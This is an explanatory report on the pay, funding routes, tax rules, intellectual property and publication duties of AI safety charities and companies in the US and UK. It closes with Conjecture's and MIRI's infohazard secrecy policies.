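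The penalty taxes on excessive pay apply to people with substantial influence over the charity, such as directors, founders and chief executives. They usually do not apply to a researcher with no management role. They also usually do not apply to a newcomer's first contract, even a chief executive's, if it fixes the pay in advance or by a set formula. A charity that overpaid its ordinary staff could still lose its tax exemption for giving them a substantial private benefit.

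Paying an employee more than $1 million a year costs a charity more than it costs a startup, because the charity owes a 21 per cent tax on the amount above $1 million. A salary of $1.5 million would cost it an extra $105,000. The tax used to cover mainly a charity's five highest-paid employees, but Congress extended it to all employees from 2026. Few alignment charities have ever paid anyone more than $1 million, but leading AI companies now pay some researchers several times that.

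The bigger difference is that a charity has no shares to give its staff. If its board promised them a percentage of the yearly surplus, it would risk breaking the ban on private inurement. The charity can pay bonuses for good work or contribute generously to pensions, but these count towards each employee's total pay, which has to be reasonable.

### Salaries in tax filings and job adverts

Charities that file the full Form 990, the annual tax return for nonprofits, must disclose what they pay their directors, officers and best-paid employees. In 2024, MIRI paid its chair and head researcher, Eliezer Yudkowsky, $599,970 and its chief executive $241,531. In 2021, it paid one employee $599,902, more than four times what its president earned, so a charity can pay a specialist far more than the person in charge. At Redwood in 2024, the chief scientist earned $314,922 and the chief executive $272,164.

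Several METR staff also received pay from a related organisation that year. Counting both amounts, METR's founder, Elizabeth Barnes, earned about $248,000, and the best-paid person in the filing earned about $268,000.

METR's newer job adverts offer higher salaries than an older one, *Senior Software Engineer*, which gave a range of $240,558 to $318,138. By 2026, METR was offering researchers a base salary of $250,000 to $450,000, and possibly much more for exceptional candidates, in *Member of Technical Staff, Research*. The range in *Platform Engineer, Application Security* was $328,000 to $579,000. These are different jobs, so the figures do not measure a pay rise, but METR clearly does not expect people to work for a typical charity salary. On its *Careers* page, METR describes its base salaries as "competitive with top AI labs".

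| Employer and job | Pay | Type of figure | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI, chair and head researcher | $599,970 | Paid in 2024 | ProPublica |
| Redwood, chief scientist | $314,922 | Paid in 2024 | ProPublica |
| METR, best-paid person in its filing | $268,462 | Paid in 2024, including a related organisation | ProPublica |
| METR, researcher | $250,000–$450,000 | Advertised base salary | METR |
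| METR, application security engineer | $328,000–$579,000 | Advertised salary | METR |

METR's claim is plausible for base salaries. Salaries in Anthropic's 2025 adverts for alignment researchers commonly started a little above $300,000, well within METR's range. The difference is in shares. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in December 2025 that OpenAI's stock pay averaged about $1.5 million per employee that year. That is more than two and a half times the top of METR's highest advertised range, before salary.

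Pay at the smaller safety companies is harder to find out because Goodfire, Irregular and SSI do not have to publish what they pay individual employees. California requires employers with at least 15 staff to put a salary range in their job adverts, but the range need not include shares, so an advert can leave out much of what a startup offers. Startups have traditionally paid lower salaries and made up the difference with shares. But Goodfire, which has just raised $150 million, can afford high salaries as well as shares, so it may not pay less in cash than METR does.

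### What a share grant is worth

Startups usually give new employees options, which are rights to buy ordinary shares later at a fixed price. The employee earns them gradually, normally over four years, and gets none if she leaves in the first year. The fixed price is usually well below what the investors paid, because investors hold preferred shares, which are paid out before ordinary ones when the company is sold.

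Suppose the invented lab offers a researcher $250,000 a year and options on 60,000 shares, or 0.5 per cent of the company, at 75 cents each. A charity offers her $350,000 a year and no shares. Over four years she would give up $400,000 in salary by joining the lab. At the investors' price of $2.50 a share, her options are worth $105,000 on paper, so she would be financially better off at the lab only if its shares rose in value. The table shows her position if someone buys the company after four years, before tax and ignoring dilution.

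| Sale price of the company | Value of her options | Compared with the charity job |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (the lab fails) | $0 | $400,000 worse off |
| $12 million | $0 | $400,000 worse off |
| $30 million | $105,000 | $295,000 worse off |
| $89 million | $400,000 | The same |
| $300 million | $1,455,000 | $1,055,000 better off |

A sale at $12 million leaves her with nothing because the investors take $10 million first. The remaining $2 million is 25 cents for each of the other 8 million shares, less than the 75 cents per share she would have to pay. The company must roughly triple in value before she catches up with the charity salary. If she thinks it will either sell for $300 million or fail completely, the lab is the better bet only when she puts the chance of a sale above 27 per cent. Two later funding rounds that each sold 20 per cent of the company would cut her gain from the $300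 million sale to $915,000 and raise the necessary chance to about 44 per cent.

She may also have to pay before she knows the result. Many companies cancel an employee's options about three months after she leaves unless she buys the shares. In this example, buying them would cost her up to $45,000, and she might never be able to sell them.

OpenAI has several times arranged for staff to sell some of their shares to investors, so employees can turn part of their grants into cash without waiting for a stock-market listing. Staff at SSI who held shares when its valuation rose from $5 billion to $30 billion became much richer on paper within months, but they needed a buyer and the company's permission to turn any of that gain into cash.

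### Researchers who accept less

Some researchers will take lower pay for work they believe in or for more freedom to choose and publish it. In *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (2004), the economist Scott Stern compared the job offers that individual biologists received after their postdoctoral training. Firms that let their scientists publish and follow the wider research in their field tended to offer the same person less money. Comparing offers to the same person removes much of the effect of differences in ability. But the biologists were choosing between ordinary industry salaries, so the result may not hold when one offer includes more than a million dollars a year in stock.

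The nonprofits' filings show some sign of the same willingness. Redwood paid its chief scientist and its chief executive almost exactly the same in 2024 as in 2023, while AI companies were raising their offers, and both stayed. Barnes had worked at OpenAI before she founded the group that became METR. Others have moved from nonprofits to companies. Evan Hubinger, whom MIRI paid just under $150,000 a year, later joined Anthropic to work on alignment. Pay may not be the reason for such moves, because large AI companies also offer researchers more computing power and access to unreleased models. The filings also don't include people who decided against applying to a nonprofit because of the pay.

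METR's recent adverts suggest that it does not want to rely on people's willingness to accept lower pay. A charity that pays well below the market may still attract committed people, but it will lose some who have children, debts or relatives to support, and it may struggle to hire specialists such as security engineers, who are in demand everywhere. METR also has an advantage over startups in hiring skilled foreign workers. Most US companies must enter a yearly lottery for H-1B visas, but nonprofit research organisations are exempt from the annual limit. METR told applicants for its software engineering job that it could probably sponsor an H-1B visa.

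Shares can also make it expensive for an employee to speak freely. When Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on AI governance at OpenAI, resigned in 2024, the company asked him to sign an agreement never to criticise it. Staff who refused to sign risked losing shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused, and said his shares made up about 85 per cent of his family's wealth. After the news site Vox reported on the agreements, OpenAI said it would not take back anyone's vested shares.

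## When philanthropists may fund a company

US law allows a charity to fund a safety company, but the charity must be able to show that the money buys something of public value and does not simply enrich the owners. How much work this takes depends mainly on the kind of charity.

The strictest rules apply to private foundations, which are charities funded by one or a few donors, such as a rich family. Congress imposed these rules in 1969 after complaints that some families were using foundations to avoid tax and control businesses. The rules matter to alignment groups because much of the field's money has come from a few very rich people.

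### Grants with expenditure responsibility

Section 4945 of the Internal Revenue Code taxes private foundations on spending outside a list of permitted purposes, which includes scientific and educational work. According to the IRS's *Grants to noncharitable organizations*, a foundation that makes an ordinary grant to a company must be reasonably assured that the company will use the money only for those purposes.

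Alignment research can count as scientific or educational work, unlike advertising a product. Most companies do both, so a foundation usually pays for a specific project, such as a public test for deceptive behaviour in AI models. Charities have more freedom in how they spend grants. Open Philanthropy's *Apollo Research* (2023) records a grant of $1,535,480 for the group's startup costs, and Open Philanthropy later recommended $2,178,700 for its general support. Apollo was not yet a company then. Now that it is a PBC, a foundation would find it much harder to justify giving it an unrestricted grant.

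The foundation must also exercise expenditure responsibility, a set of checks and reports that the IRS's *IRC Section 4945(h)* describes. Before paying, the foundation looks into the company's history, its managers and their experience. The inquiry can be short if the grant is small or the foundation already knows the company.

An officer of the company then signs an agreement to repay any money it does not use for the grant's purpose, report every year on spending and progress, and let the foundation inspect its books. The company also promises not to spend the grant on lobbying or elections, and it has to keep unspent money in a separate fund. The foundation describes the grant in Form 990-PF, its yearly tax return, and keeps the agreement and the company's reports in case the IRS asks for them.

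Mistakes in this paperwork can be expensive even if the company spends the money well. In *Mannheimer Charitable Trust v. Commissioner*, the US Tax Court held that a foundation had failed the test because its documents lacked the promises the regulations require. In another case, the IRS ruled that a foundation had not exercised expenditure responsibility because it left a grant off its tax return and added it only after the deadline. The IRS is more lenient when the company misuses the money, since the foundation can avoid the tax by taking reasonable steps to recover what the company misspent and withholding further payments.

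The IRS charges the foundation 20 per cent of an improper grant, and a further 100 per cent if the foundation does not correct the problem in time. A manager who knowingly and willfully agreed to the grant owes 5 per cent of the grant, up to $10,000, and one who refuses to help correct it owes 50 per cent, up to $20,000.

These rules also apply to PBCs. A charter that names AI safety as a public benefit may help convince a foundation's lawyer that a project is charitable, but the PBC still has to sign the agreement and file the reports. Grants to public charities, which have broad enough public support to be exempt from the private foundation rules, don't carry these requirements.

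### When a grant enriches the owners

Even a grant for good research can benefit shareholders. In the earlier invented example, a lab's founders and staff hold 8 million shares, and investors pay $10 million for another 4 million. Suppose a foundation gives the lab $1 million for a publicly available safety test that it was going to build anyway. The lab then needs only $9 million from investors, so it sells them 3.6 million shares, and the founders and staff keep 69 per cent of the company instead of 67 per cent. If a buyer later pays $300 million for the lab, the founders and staff get about $207 million instead of $200 million, and the foundation gets nothing.

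The result is different if no investor would have paid for the test. The lab still has to raise $10 million for its other work, and the grant funds research that would not otherwise have happened. A foundation therefore has to work out what the company would do without the grant, which is hard because the company has an incentive to say it needs the money.

The law allows some private benefit if it is an unavoidable side effect of the charitable work and small compared with the benefit to the public. The IRS's *Determination Letter 201451043* (2014) revoked one foundation's exemption over arrangements that substantially benefited private parties. The examiners also found that the foundation had made grants without exercising expenditure responsibility, failed to pay out enough of its income and held too large a stake in a business.

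A foundation normally cannot make a grant or loan to a company if the foundation's main donors, its managers and their families together hold more than 35 per cent of the company's votes. The regulation in the IRS's *Expenditures for noncharitable purposes* (2012) counts such a company as an insider of the foundation, so the grant or loan is normally self-dealing, which carries its own penalty taxes. If a billionaire owned 40 per cent of the voting shares in a safety startup, his foundation could not give it a grant, however useful the research.

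### Program-related investments

A private foundation can also lend money to a company or buy its shares as a program-related investment (PRI), which it makes mainly for a charitable purpose. Section 4944 of the Code taxes foundations on investments so risky that they endanger the charity's work, but exempts PRIs. The IRS's *IRC Section 4944(c)* lists three tests:

- The main purpose is charitable, scientific, educational or another purpose on the permitted list.
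- Earning income or selling at a profit is not a significant purpose.
- Influencing legislation or elections is not a purpose at all.

To pass the first test, the investment must significantly further the foundation's charitable work, and the foundation must make it only for that reason. Buying a company's shares and giving the dividends to charity does not qualify, since any profitable company could pay dividends.

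The second test is that profit must not be a significant purpose of the investment. A PRI may turn out to be very profitable, but the IRS will consider whether people interested only in profit would have invested on the same terms. If venture funds are competing to buy a lab's shares, a foundation that joins them will have trouble passing this test. The foundation is in a stronger position if the lab cannot find enough investors because its most useful work will never sell.

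Two of the regulations' examples are close to this situation. In the first, a foundation buys ordinary shares in a drug company that is developing a vaccine for a disease mainly affecting poor people. The expected return is too low for investors to fund the work. The company agrees to sell the vaccine to poor people at an affordable price, and to publish its results promptly as long as this does not endanger its patents. In the second, a foundation buys shares in a recycling business on the same terms as a few commercial investors. Although the business might become very profitable, the purchase qualifies because the business could not raise enough from the commercial investors.

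A foundation investing in an alignment lab could ask for promises, for example that the lab will publish its safety tests or let academic researchers use its tools for free. The law does not require such a promise, but the IRS says a condition agreed at the outset can be an important sign of a charitable purpose. The promise would also give the foundation something to enforce if the lab changed direction.

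The IRS judges a program-related investment (PRI) by the facts at the time the foundation made it, so the investment does not become a violation if the lab later fails. But a serious change can end its PRI status, for example if the lab uses the money for an illegal or purely private purpose. Any tax under section 4944 then starts no earlier than 30 days after the foundation learns of the change.

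If an investment does not qualify as a programme-related investment (PRI) and is also imprudent, the foundation owes a tax of 10 per cent of the amount invested. Slides from UTCLE, the University of Texas law school's training programme for lawyers, list a further 25 per cent tax on investments that the foundation does not correct, and smaller taxes on its managers. A PRI in a company also requires expenditure responsibility, so it takes more legal work than a grant.

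### Buying research and investing the endowment

A foundation can hire a company to do research. If it pays a fair price for work that it needs for its own charitable programme, the payment is not a grant and normally does not require expenditure responsibility. An unreasonable fee can count as improper spending under section 4945, unless the foundation can show that it believed in good faith that the fee was reasonable. A foundation that buys a report it does not need, to keep a lab going, is making a grant and should do the paperwork for one.

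A foundation can also invest its endowment in a company to earn money. The investment does not have to pass the PRI tests, but the foundation's managers must use ordinary business care and prudence. They judge each investment as part of the whole portfolio, so $1 million in a risky startup is easier to defend for a foundation with $1 billion than for one with $5 million. Since 2015 the IRS has accepted that managers may consider how an investment relates to the foundation's mission, even if another investment would earn more.

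Ownership limits apply to endowment investments but not to program-related investments (PRIs). A foundation and its insiders together may generally hold no more than 20 per cent of a company's voting shares. If the foundation's main donor already holds 15 per cent of a lab, the foundation can buy only another 5 per cent for its endowment. A foundation may hold up to 2 per cent regardless of how much its insiders own.

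### The yearly payout

The choice between these forms also affects a foundation's annual budget. Under section 4942, a private foundation must spend about 5 per cent of the value of its investments on charitable purposes each year. Grants count towards this total, and so do PRIs, as The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *IRS Issues Rules Favorable to Foundations on Program-Related Investments* explained. An endowment investment does not count, even if the company does excellent safety research.

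A foundation with $100 million must pay out about $5 million by the end of the following year. Suppose it has paid $4 million. It could pay out the remaining $1 million as a grant to the invented lab or as a program-related investment (PRI) in it, but buying the lab's shares for its endowment would not count. If it misses the deadline, it owes a tax of 30 per cent of the shortfall, or $300,000, and must still pay out the missing $1 million. According to the IRS's *Taxes on failure to distribute income*, it owes a further 100 per cent tax if it does not make up the shortfall within 90 days of being notified.

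When a company repays a loan that a foundation made as a program-related investment (PRI), the foundation has to spend the money again, because the repayment adds to the amount it must pay out that year, according to the IRS's *Tax on private foundation failure to distribute income*. The same $1 million can therefore fund one safety project after another, provided the companies repay it.

### Donors outside the foundation rules

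Many donors use a donor-advised fund, an account at a public charity from which the donor recommends grants. The charity, known as the sponsor, legally owns the money. Section 4966 of the Code allows it to pay a company only for a charitable purpose and with expenditure responsibility, and sets a 20 per cent tax on payments that break this rule. The largest sponsors, such as Fidelity Charitable, generally avoid these requirements by paying only recognised public charities. A donor who wants to fund a safety company may therefore have to find a more flexible sponsor.

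Public charities that collect donations and pass them on as grants have lighter duties. Section 4945 does not apply to them, but the IRS still expects them to follow a 1968 ruling on grants to bodies without charitable status. The charity must control how the company uses the money and keep records showing that it went on charitable work. It must also decide for itself whether to make the grant. A donor cannot deduct a gift to a charity that has agreed to pass the money on to a company the donor has chosen.

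A rich donor can avoid almost all of these rules by giving up the deduction. Priscilla Chan and Mark Zuckerberg set up the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative in 2015 as a limited liability company (LLC). An LLC may give to charities, buy shares, lobby and pay companies for research without expenditure responsibility or a yearly payout. Its owners can usually take a deduction only when the LLC gives to a charity. For someone in the top US tax bracket, the deduction on a $1 million gift can be worth up to about $350,000. An outright gift to a company can also count for tax purposes as a gift to its shareholders.

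Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped build Skype, pays companies through Survival and Flourishing Corp (SFC), a public benefit corporation whose main client is Tallinn. Its template for these payments, Survival and Flourishing .Com's *Grant Funding Award*, is much shorter than a foundation's agreement would be. The company agrees to use the money for a stated purpose, send any reports SFC asks for, and protect Tallinn and SFC from claims arising from its business. The template has no clause on repayment, shares or publication.

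### The position in the UK

England and Wales have no separate legal class of private foundation, no compulsory payout and no equivalent of expenditure responsibility. The Charity Commission's guidance on grants to organisations that are not charities relies on the broader principle that trustees may fund only work that furthers their charity's own purposes for the public benefit. They should limit the grant to that work, check that the company can do it and monitor the results. They can pay a fair share of the company's overheads for the project, but should not give it money to spend as it likes. Any gain to the company's owners must be incidental.

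Trustees can also make a social investment, which is meant both to further the charity's purposes and to earn a financial return. Parliament gave charities an explicit power to do this in 2016. Trustees must consider whether they need advice, be satisfied that the investment is in the charity's interests, and review it from time to time.

The British rule is more flexible than the American one. A British charity can say that it bought a safety company's shares partly to make money, while an American foundation that said so would probably lose program-related investment (PRI) treatment. The main tax penalty also differs. A British charity that spends money on something non-charitable can lose tax relief on the same amount of income, and its trustees may have to repay the loss themselves if they acted improperly.

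American foundations can also fund British companies if they exercise expenditure responsibility as usual. According to the IRS's *Grants by private foundations*, they can phrase the required restrictions in terms of foreign law, and a lawyer's opinion will ordinarily show that the restrictions are strict enough. A British charity can be easier to fund than a British company, because a foundation may treat the charity like an American one if the foundation's managers reasonably judge that it meets the same standard.

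### One million dollars by each route

The table shows what happens if an American funder puts $1 million into the hypothetical lab. The investments buy 400,000 of its 12 million shares at $2.50 each.

| Route | Paperwork | What the funder may get back | What must be public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foundation grant | Inquiry, signed agreement, separate fund, yearly reports | Only money the lab does not use as agreed | The grant, in the foundation's tax return |
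| PRI in shares | The same checks, a share purchase agreement and evidence for the three tests | A share of the sale price: $10 million if the lab sells for $300 million | The investment, in the tax return |
| Research contract | A contract and evidence that the price is fair | The research | The spending, in the tax return |
| Endowment investment | Ordinary investment documents and evidence of prudence | The same $10 million, less 1.39% tax on the gain | The holding, in the tax return |
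| Donor-advised fund | The sponsor's inquiry, agreement and reports | Nothing for the donor | The grant, in the sponsor's tax return, usually without the donor's name |
| Grant from a public charity | An agreement and records of how the lab spends the money | Only money the lab does not use as agreed | The grant, in the charity's tax return |
| Donor's own LLC | Whatever the donor and the lab agree | Whatever the donor and the lab agree | Nothing |

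These tax returns do not include the research itself. Research generally has to serve the public interest to count as charitable, so foundations often require publication in the agreement. Ordinary investors have no such duty, and a lab funded by an LLC or an endowment can keep its research secret if the investor does not object.

The foundation could also lend the lab $1 million for five years at 2 per cent interest. It would get back $1.1 million if the lab survived and perhaps nothing if it failed. Shares would return more if the lab sold for $300 million, but they would make the foundation a part-owner with a financial interest in the lab's products. If the shares were a program-related investment (PRI), $1 million of the $10 million from the sale would be added to the foundation's required payout for that year, and the remaining $9 million could stay in the endowment.

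A grant is probably the simplest choice for a single piece of public research that the lab would not otherwise do. Shares make more sense if the whole company serves the foundation's purpose and might become valuable, since the foundation then keeps some of the gain that would otherwise go to the other owners. Legal costs are not much lower for small investments, so a foundation can more easily justify a program-related investment (PRI) of $1 million than one of $50,000.

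### What funders choose to support

Most of the large philanthropic funders of AI safety could legally pay companies, but their own policies are often stricter than the law. Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until late 2025, recommends grants on behalf of Good Ventures and other donors. In its *Frequently Asked Questions* for founders of new AI safety organisations, it says it is open to funding public benefit corporations if their work has a charitable purpose. It does not expect to fund other companies, but it may refer promising ones to investors who care about safety.

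This is a preference, not a legal requirement, since an ordinary company can receive a foundation grant on the same legal terms as a PBC. Coefficient says that funding any for-profit adds some complexity and time. Its preference for PBCs may be an easy way to screen out companies with little interest in the public good, but it is awkward for founders in Britain, which has no exact equivalent. A British group could incorporate in Delaware instead, or write a public purpose into its articles of association and hope that Coefficient accepts it.

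Coefficient offers between $200,000 and $2 million to develop an idea, $2 million to $20 million to launch an organisation, and $20 million to $200 million or more for groups with exceptional founders or a strong record. When Connor Leahy was starting Conjecture, he found grantmakers generally unwilling to give an unproven team an eight-figure sum. A team like his could now at least apply for that much as a charity.

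Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, seems to have become more open to companies. In an earlier call for AI governance projects, it expected grants to projects inside companies to be "somewhat rare, for logistical reasons". Its *Request for Proposals*, which closed in January 2026, invited applicants from industry but warned that organisations without charitable status under US law would need extra checks.

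The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which recommends grants for Tallinn, is more open to funding companies. It can recommend money for companies in the United States, the UK, Canada and Australia (SFF, 2026). Companies elsewhere may have to accept stricter conditions, such as a commitment to open-source development, to satisfy American charity law and norms. Paying a company requires one to three months of checks, while a charity typically gets its money in about 20 working days.

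For its 2026 round, the Survival and Flourishing Fund expected to distribute $20 million to $40 million across AI and several other causes. It decides case by case whether to invest in a company or give it a non-dilutive grant, for which the company issues no shares. A company must already be incorporated and have a bank account, while a nonprofit without charity status needs a charity to host or sponsor it.

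The Long-Term Future Fund, which Leahy had also mentioned in 2022, has closed, and EA Funds has replaced it with the Transformative AI Fund (*The Long-Term Future Fund has closed*). EA Funds launched the new fund with about $1 million and hopes to raise much more. EA Funds invites applications from individuals, new organisations and existing organisations with a new idea, and does not limit applications to charities.

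Some smaller programmes also accept companies but want a reason to help them. The Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that supports research on emerging technology, asks companies to explain why they need a grant, according to *Request for Proposals, AI Safety Grant*. This is a sensible question for any charity, because the answer helps show whether the grant will pay for extra research or just save the owners money. The AI Safety Fund, which leading AI developers and philanthropists set up in 2023, invited "for-profit mission-driven entities" to apply for grants of $350,000 to $600,000 in a call on biosecurity and cybersecurity.

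Schmidt Sciences, the nonprofit of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy, has given its AI safety grants mainly to academic researchers. A funder that prefers academics is unlikely to choose a company with a product to build, so this preference may be as much of an obstacle to a startup as any tax rule.

Government funders work under different rules. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models, launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with £15 million from public and private partners. The project offered grants of up to £1 million, computing credits from Amazon Web Services, and possible venture investment from private funders for researchers who wanted to start companies. A public grant to a British company can count as a subsidy. A company can usually receive up to £315,000 in small subsidies over three financial years with few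 checks. Above that, the public body must show that the subsidy serves a public policy aim, is proportionate and does not distort competition too much.

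## Publication, patents and confidentiality

Ownership of research results depends on the contracts that staff, investors and customers have signed, so a funder does not automatically own what the researchers discover. These contracts are much the same at a charity and at a company. The bigger legal difference is that a US research charity usually has to make its results public, while a company may keep them secret indefinitely.

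### Who owns a result

In the United States an invention initially belongs to the person who made it, so employers ask new staff to sign an agreement that transfers their inventions. The wording matters. A Stanford University researcher agreed to assign his future inventions to the university. Later, while learning a technique at the biotechnology company Cetus, he signed a form that assigned them to Cetus. The courts treated the Stanford agreement as a promise to transfer rights later and the Cetus form as an immediate transfer, so Roche, which had bought that part of Cetus, kept its share of the rights. In 2011 the Supreme Court confirmed in *Stanford v. Roche* that federal funding for the research did not change this.

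Copyright covers papers and code, and in the US and Britain employers own the copyright in what employees write as part of their jobs. Britain's Patents Act 1977 also gives employers most inventions that staff make in their normal duties. Alignment groups rely heavily on interns, visiting fellows and contractors, so they have to be careful about ownership. Without a signed agreement, a contractor normally keeps the copyright in the code she writes, even if the lab paid for it.

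Investors own shares in a company, and the company owns the results. Before investing, venture funds usually check that everyone has signed the agreement transferring their work to the company, since a later buyer will want the methods as well as the staff. A large investor may also negotiate a licence to use the company's work. Microsoft, which owns a share of OpenAI, signed an agreement in 2025 that let it use OpenAI's models and products until 2032. A charity also owns its results, so Apollo Research had to buy its intellectual property from the nonprofit it left.

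A customer's rights to research depend on the contract, and nonprofits can sign away as much as companies do. The Midwest Research Institute, a nonprofit that did research for businesses, had a standard agreement that made every project report the sponsor's property, according to the court in *Midwest Research Institute v. United States* (1983).

An IRS training text describes a case that shows how far a sponsor's rights can reach. Petr Taborsky worked on a university research project for a power company and asked the company to pay him for his findings. The company refused, saying the research contract already gave it the results. He fought to keep his notebooks, the university accused him of stealing trade secrets, and in 1990 a court convicted him and sentenced him to house arrest.

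### Patents and trade secrets

A patent lets its owner stop others from using an invention, usually for 20 years from the application date. In return, the owner has to explain the invention well enough for another expert to reproduce it. Patent offices normally publish an application 18 months after filing. In the US, an inventor can publish a paper and still apply for a patent within 12 months, but in most of Europe an earlier paper destroys the right to a patent. A lab that wants European patents therefore has to file before it posts its results online.

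Patents are a poor fit for much alignment research. Patent offices do not grant patents on mathematical methods alone, but an applicant may succeed by tying the method to a specific technical use. Infringement is also hard to detect, because an AI developer could use a patented training method without anyone else knowing.

A trade secret is information that is valuable because competitors do not have it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. Protection can last indefinitely, but the owner has no claim against someone who discovers the same thing independently. Researchers who change labs may use their general skills at the new one but not their former lab's secrets. Trade secrets suit training methods and datasets better than patents do, and they give a company a reason not to publish. Outsiders can learn more about safety methods from a lab that patents its work than from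 one that keeps it secret.

### When a US charity must make its results public

Under a Treasury regulation, the IRS's *§ 1.501(c)(3)–1* (2019), a scientific organisation must serve a public interest, not a private one. Its research can be basic or applied, but routine testing or inspection of the kind that businesses ordinarily do is not scientific research. An alignment charity that invents a test for deception in AI models is clearly doing research. If it then runs the same test on every new model for a fee, the IRS might see that as closer to product inspection.

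Research is in the public interest if it meets any one of three conditions:

- The charity makes the results, including any patents, copyrights, processes and formulae, available to the public on a nondiscriminatory basis.
- The charity does the research for the federal government, a state or a local authority.
- The research is directed towards benefiting the public. Examples include educating students, looking for a cure for a disease, and gathering scientific information that the charity publishes in a form interested people can get.

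A sponsor may own the patents from research that benefits the public in one of these ways. If a company pays a charity to develop a safety test, for example, the company can own the patent as long as the charity publishes what it learned.

An organisation cannot qualify as scientific if it does research only for its creators and they are not charities. So a for-profit AI developer could not set up a research charity that did research only for the developer. Nor can an organisation qualify if it keeps more than an insubstantial part of the patents, copyrights, processes or formulae from its research and does not make them available to the public. It can, however, own patents that it is willing to license without discrimination.

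A charity may grant one company an exclusive licence only if there is no other practicable way to put the invention to public use. This exception makes sense for a drug, because a manufacturer may not pay for years of trials if competitors can sell the same product. An alignment charity would find it harder to justify an exclusive licence, because several AI developers can usually adopt a software method cheaply and at the same time.

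A charity can do some research that fails these tests and keep its exemption, as long as such research is not its primary purpose. The Charity Commission in England and Wales similarly expects a charity's research to produce useful knowledge and the charity to share that knowledge with the public. Companies have no such duty, and PBC status does not create one.

### Research for a paying sponsor

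In 1965 the IRS refused to treat an organisation that funded the development of farm machinery as scientific. The patents on a new machine might be licensed to selected manufacturers on restrictive terms, and the agency decided that the public would benefit only indirectly.

The IRS's *Rev. Rul. 76-296* (1976) dealt with a scientific charity that did research under contract for private companies, which owned the results and any patents. In most projects the charity published its findings during the work or soon after finishing, waiting only long enough for the sponsor to apply for a patent. The agency accepted this as research in the public interest. Because a patent alone does not give the public enough information, the charity must also publish substantially all the information that would be useful to interested people, as promptly as it can without endangering the patent.

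In other projects, the same charity agreed not to publish because the sponsor wanted to keep a process secret. It also delayed publication when the sponsor put off applying for a patent so that it could control when competitors learned of the work. The IRS classed these projects as unrelated business, so the charity had to pay tax on any profit from them.

The tax is a fairly small deterrent. Suppose an AI company pays an alignment charity $500,000 for a project that costs $400,000, and asks the charity to keep the results secret until a product launch. The charity would owe 21 per cent of its $100,000 profit, or about $21,000. It might owe nothing if it mainly does fundamental research with freely available results, because the Code exempts such organisations' research income. Losing its tax exemption would be much more serious, but that becomes a risk only when secret work becomes a large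 part of what the charity does.

The IRS applied the publication test again in a 2009 memorandum, according to *IRS Says Research Charity Will Keep Its Tax Exemption* in The Chronicle of Philanthropy. A corporate sponsor kept the rights to a charity's research, but the charity had published two papers in journals that anyone could obtain. The IRS found no sign that the charity had unreasonably delayed publication, and the charity kept its exemption.

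### Two reasons for keeping quiet

The sponsors that asked for secrecy in the 1976 ruling wanted to protect their business. Alignment groups have an additional reason for secrecy, the fear that a result would help someone build dangerous AI sooner. Researchers call such results infohazards, meaning true information that could cause harm if it spread. For example, a study of why a model fails to follow instructions may also show how to make the next model more capable.

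Whom a lab is willing to tell about a result can help show whether it keeps the result confidential for safety or for commercial advantage. A lab that fears misuse might share the result with a careful competitor but not with its own customers, while a lab protecting its sales would do the opposite. A commercial secret also loses its value once competitors catch up, but a lab may worry for much longer about where an idea could lead.

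Outsiders cannot tell whether a lab is withholding a result for safety or for profit, and a lab can have both motives for the same result. A faster way to train neural networks, for example, is worth a lot of money, and people who fear rapid progress in AI would also consider it dangerous.

### Conjecture's infohazard policy

When Conjecture launched in April 2022, it announced that it would not disclose research by default and would not normally release its models. Connor Leahy said the founders had struggled to contain risky ideas at EleutherAI, where volunteers worked in the open. He wanted every release to be deliberate, since information can't be taken back once it has spread.

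In July, Conjecture's *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022) set out the detailed rules. They applied only to information that could speed up the arrival of artificial general intelligence, such as code, techniques and theories for training networks faster, and not to matters that might embarrass the company. Staff also had to hide Conjecture's use of, or interest in, published techniques of this kind, because revealing it could draw attention to them.

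Conjecture gave every project one of three levels of secrecy, partly because secrets become harder to keep as more people learn them. If each person has a 95 per cent chance of keeping a secret, the chance that 30 people all keep it is 21 per cent.

| Level | Who could know | Who had to agree to the next, more open level |
|---|---|---|
| Secret | Named individuals on a written list | Every member of the project, and the infohazard coordinator |
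| Private | Named groups, such as "Conjecture and Redwood" | Every member of the project, and a strong majority of trusted outsiders |
| Public | Anyone | None, because this was the most open level |

Leahy was the infohazard coordinator and had access to all secret and private projects. If he could not act, the role passed to Gabriel Alfour, then Sid Black, then Adam Shimi. Leahy and the project's leader chose each project's secrecy level when it began. Anyone could ask to make a project secret, and Leahy had to justify a refusal. New projects were to be secret by default if they could conceivably improve AI capabilities.

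A member who wanted to add someone to a secret project first spoke to its leader and then told the other members, who could object. Leahy made the final decision if there was a dispute. He could also veto the newcomer even if everyone else agreed, though he was supposed to do so only if he had private information against that person.

Under these rules it was much easier to keep a result secret than to publish it, because any member of a project could block publication and nobody could force it. Conjecture was still choosing its trusted outsiders and was considering the alignment researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky, Paul Christiano, Evan Hubinger and John Wentworth. They could have stopped a release by voting against it, but they could not have challenged the secrecy of a project they had never heard of.

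Staff signed nondisclosure agreements, and anyone who intentionally leaked information, including senior leaders, would be dismissed immediately. Leahy decided whether a leak was intentional. If Leahy himself was accused, Alfour would decide, possibly with help from outside reviewers. The whole company was to review the policy every three months.

The policy's weak point was Leahy's double role. He was chief executive of a company that planned to sell software running on its own models, so a faster training method would have been both an infohazard and a commercial advantage. The policy did not cover purely commercial secrets, but only people with access to a project could check whether it was being kept secret for safety or for profit. It also gave staff the awkward advice to admit that they were following a secrecy policy if asked directly, but in most conversations to avoid implying that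 there were any secrets.

### MIRI's nondisclosure policy

MIRI, a nonprofit, had adopted a similar default four years earlier. In *2018 update*, Nate Soares (2018), who ran MIRI at the time, announced that it would keep most results internal unless it explicitly decided to release them, usually because it expected a specific safety benefit. He acknowledged that people naturally expect a nonprofit to do good by publishing its ideas regularly.

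Soares thought the research might resemble interval arithmetic, which tracks the possible error in each calculation. Interval arithmetic makes computers more reliable without making them faster, so everyone should have it. Or the research might resemble probability theory, which nobody needs in order to build a program that recognises cats, but which was central to how researchers discovered machine learning. He thought it was very difficult to know in advance which kind of idea MIRI had found, and this was his reason for long delays.

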